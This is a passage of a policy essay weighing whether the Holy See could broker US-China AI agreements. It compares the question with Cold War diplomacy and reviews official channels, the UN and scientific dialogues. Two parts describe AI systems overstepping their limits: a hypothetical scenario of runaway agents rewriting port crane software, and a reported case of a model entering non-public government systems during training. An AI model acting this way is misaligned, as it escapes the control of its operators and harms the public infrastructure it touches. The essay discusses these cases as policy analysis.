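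Praise can make an agreement worthwhile if cheating is difficult and the political embarrassment is large. If there were no chance of cheating and the embarrassment subtracted 12 points, the same agreement would be worth −2. If praise halved the embarrassment, the agreement would be worth 4. October 1962 was closer to this case, because Khrushchev risked humiliation and the Americans could count his missiles.

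The test ban talks of 1963 had the same difficulty, and the governments avoided it by banning only the tests they could detect from outside. AI has no obvious equivalent of an explosion in the atmosphere. Anyone can test a released model, but a government may worry more about the models its rival keeps private.

After the Shenzhen summit, for example, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a similar principle for nuclear weapons in November 2024. Neither side can easily check such a promise, because a software change may be enough to let a drone choose its own targets. China's account of the summit is also less specific. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), it records Xi's call to keep AI under human control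 but no agreed safety mechanism. The leaders did not need a mediator to make this promise, and a papal envoy could not have told either of them whether the other was keeping it.

### Who would gain from the limits Leo wants

John XXIII asked both governments to keep negotiating and proposed no terms in public. Leo has publicly asked for regulation and a slowdown, which would affect the two countries in the AI race differently.

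Leo's position on international rules is closer to Xi's than to Trump's. At Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety. EconoTimes notes that Xi had also called for shared rules and technical standards in July. An American official could therefore suspect that a papal proposal for international oversight would mainly help China.

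A slowdown might favour the United States, because a general freeze would tend to preserve any American lead. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Chinese officials could fairly ask why an American pope wants everyone to slow down now, and why a co-founder of an American AI company helped him launch his encyclical. Leo is also a Peruvian citizen and spent many years in Peru as a missionary and bishop, but that may not reassure them.

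Both governments could therefore find reasons to think Leo biased, even though he does not want either to win. The pause U Thant proposed in 1962 also favoured one side, but it was short and everyone could see the problem. It is hard to say who would gain from a year-long slowdown in AI.

Companies might object to Leo as a mediator too. The encyclical criticises the concentration of power in a few technology leaders, and an agreement would need some of those leaders to cooperate.

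### Other possible brokers

Official talks are the most obvious alternative. In September the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). This went further than the mechanism that *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described as a proposal a few days earlier. Bessent has said he also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

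The two governments do not yet use the same name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one, which refers to AI. The difference may be harmless, but officials will have to agree on which systems the channel covers.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents either side must report or what happens after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, stress that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Strains in the wider relationship between the two countries could also disrupt the talks.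 CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the possible sources of strain.

The United Nations has more standing than the Holy See to propose rules. On 23 November its secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea. The secretary-general could still help in a crisis, as U Thant did, because both governments have ambassadors at the United Nations and know how to pass a message through the office.

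By contrast, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the support of major AI companies but not of the United States or China. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Call could help companies warn one another, but it cannot settle anything between Washington and Beijing.

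Scientists already have something closer to the Andover conference. Since 2023, leading researchers from China and Western countries, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Participants can discuss how an inspection might work, which a papal diplomat could not do without expert help. They also know people in their own governments and companies they could call in an emergency, as the delegates at Andover did.

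Such meetings also have risks. In 1962 Khrushchev mistook a proposal by scientists at a Pugwash conference for an American commitment, and a Chinese official could likewise read too much into an American professor's opinion. The Holy See might be better at carrying a precise question from one government to the other, because its diplomats are used to keeping personal views separate from official messages.

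### What defenders of a papal role can reply

China has received a papal peace envoy before, so the lack of diplomatic relations with Beijing need not rule out mediation. In September 2023 Cardinal Zuppi went to Beijing to discuss Ukraine and met Li Hui, the Chinese government's envoy on the war. The agreement on bishops also gives Vatican and Chinese diplomats regular practice negotiating, and they have kept its text secret for eight years, which is better evidence of discretion than the Slipyj case. But Beijing lost little by discussing Ukraine with a cardinal, whereas AI is central to its rivalry with Washington.

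Official channels can also fail when governments need them most. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so they evidently see the weakness. A second route through Rome would be easy to maintain. The risk that official channels will fail is probably the best argument for involving the Holy See, though it supports a reserve channel and not a leading role.

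Defenders can also point out that a first agreement need not involve inspections. Governments can warn each other of accidents without counting chips, and the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information. That is a fair answer for small steps, but such steps do not affect the race itself.

A slow contest might even suit the Holy See, which kept Argentina and Chile talking about the Beagle Channel islands for six years, until their politics changed. But the islands they disputed stayed the same from 1978 to 1984, while AI systems change within months, so a proposal could be out of date before both sides had replied.

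### An incident that each government blames on the other

Suppose that in 2027 a small software firm loses control of automated agents it is testing, which are programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents begin rewriting the software that controls cranes at the ports of Los Angeles and Shanghai, and loading stops at both. The agents use a Chinese model that anyone can download, and they run on servers that an American company rents out in Malaysia. American officials suspect China because of the model, while Chinese officials suspect the United States because of the servers.

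A milder incident already happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese ministry might have reacted very differently. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

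| Step | What the governments need | Could a papal envoy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | Engineers and the company that owns the servers | No |
| Deny responsibility | A line that someone answers immediately | Only if the official line fails |
| Find the cause | Records from the servers and investigators both sides trust | Not with the analysis, but perhaps with the exchange of records |
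| Avoid retaliating too soon | A reason to wait | Yes, to some extent |
| Explain the outcome | A public account that humiliates neither side | Yes |
| Prevent a repeat | Rules for companies and a way to check them | Only as a host |

The first two steps would probably be over before an envoy could act. The calls from Andover to the Vatican, Washington and Moscow took about a day, while the agents could spread to other ports within an hour. The new incident channel exists for this kind of emergency. If Chinese officials did not answer it, the White House could ask the Vatican to pass on a denial. But the pope has no ambassador in Beijing, and his usual contacts there deal with religion and foreign policy, not port security.

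An envoy could be more useful once the cranes were working again and the investigation had stalled. The Americans would have the server records, while the Chinese might know who had modified the model. Each government could fear that handing over its information first would look like an admission or reveal how it monitors networks. The envoy could privately ask each whether it would hand over its information if the other did so at the same time. Morlion carried this kind of conditional question in 1962.

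The envoy could not tell whether the records were genuine. Both governments would need engineers to check them, perhaps including scientists who already knew one another from the dialogues. The pope would not help much by assuring Washington that Beijing was innocent because, as Kydd's work suggests, American officials would expect a peacemaker to say so whether or not it was true.

Meanwhile, politicians in both countries would be demanding a response. The pope could publicly ask the two governments to wait for the investigators, without naming a culprit. His appeal would give a cautious president something to cite against advisers who wanted to strike back at once. It would have less effect on a government that had already decided to retaliate, and it could do harm if one side had launched the attack and used the delay to destroy evidence.

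If the investigators traced the agents to the software firm, each leader would have to explain why he had accused the other. Each could say he had answered the pope's call for patience, much as Obama and Castro thanked Francis in 2014. This face-saving formula could work well because the evidence would have settled who was responsible, leaving only the embarrassment.

Preventing another incident would be harder. The governments would have to decide how companies test such agents, who may run them on rented servers and how each country could confirm that the other was enforcing the rules. Leo could offer the Vatican as a place to meet, but negotiators would still have to agree on inspections.
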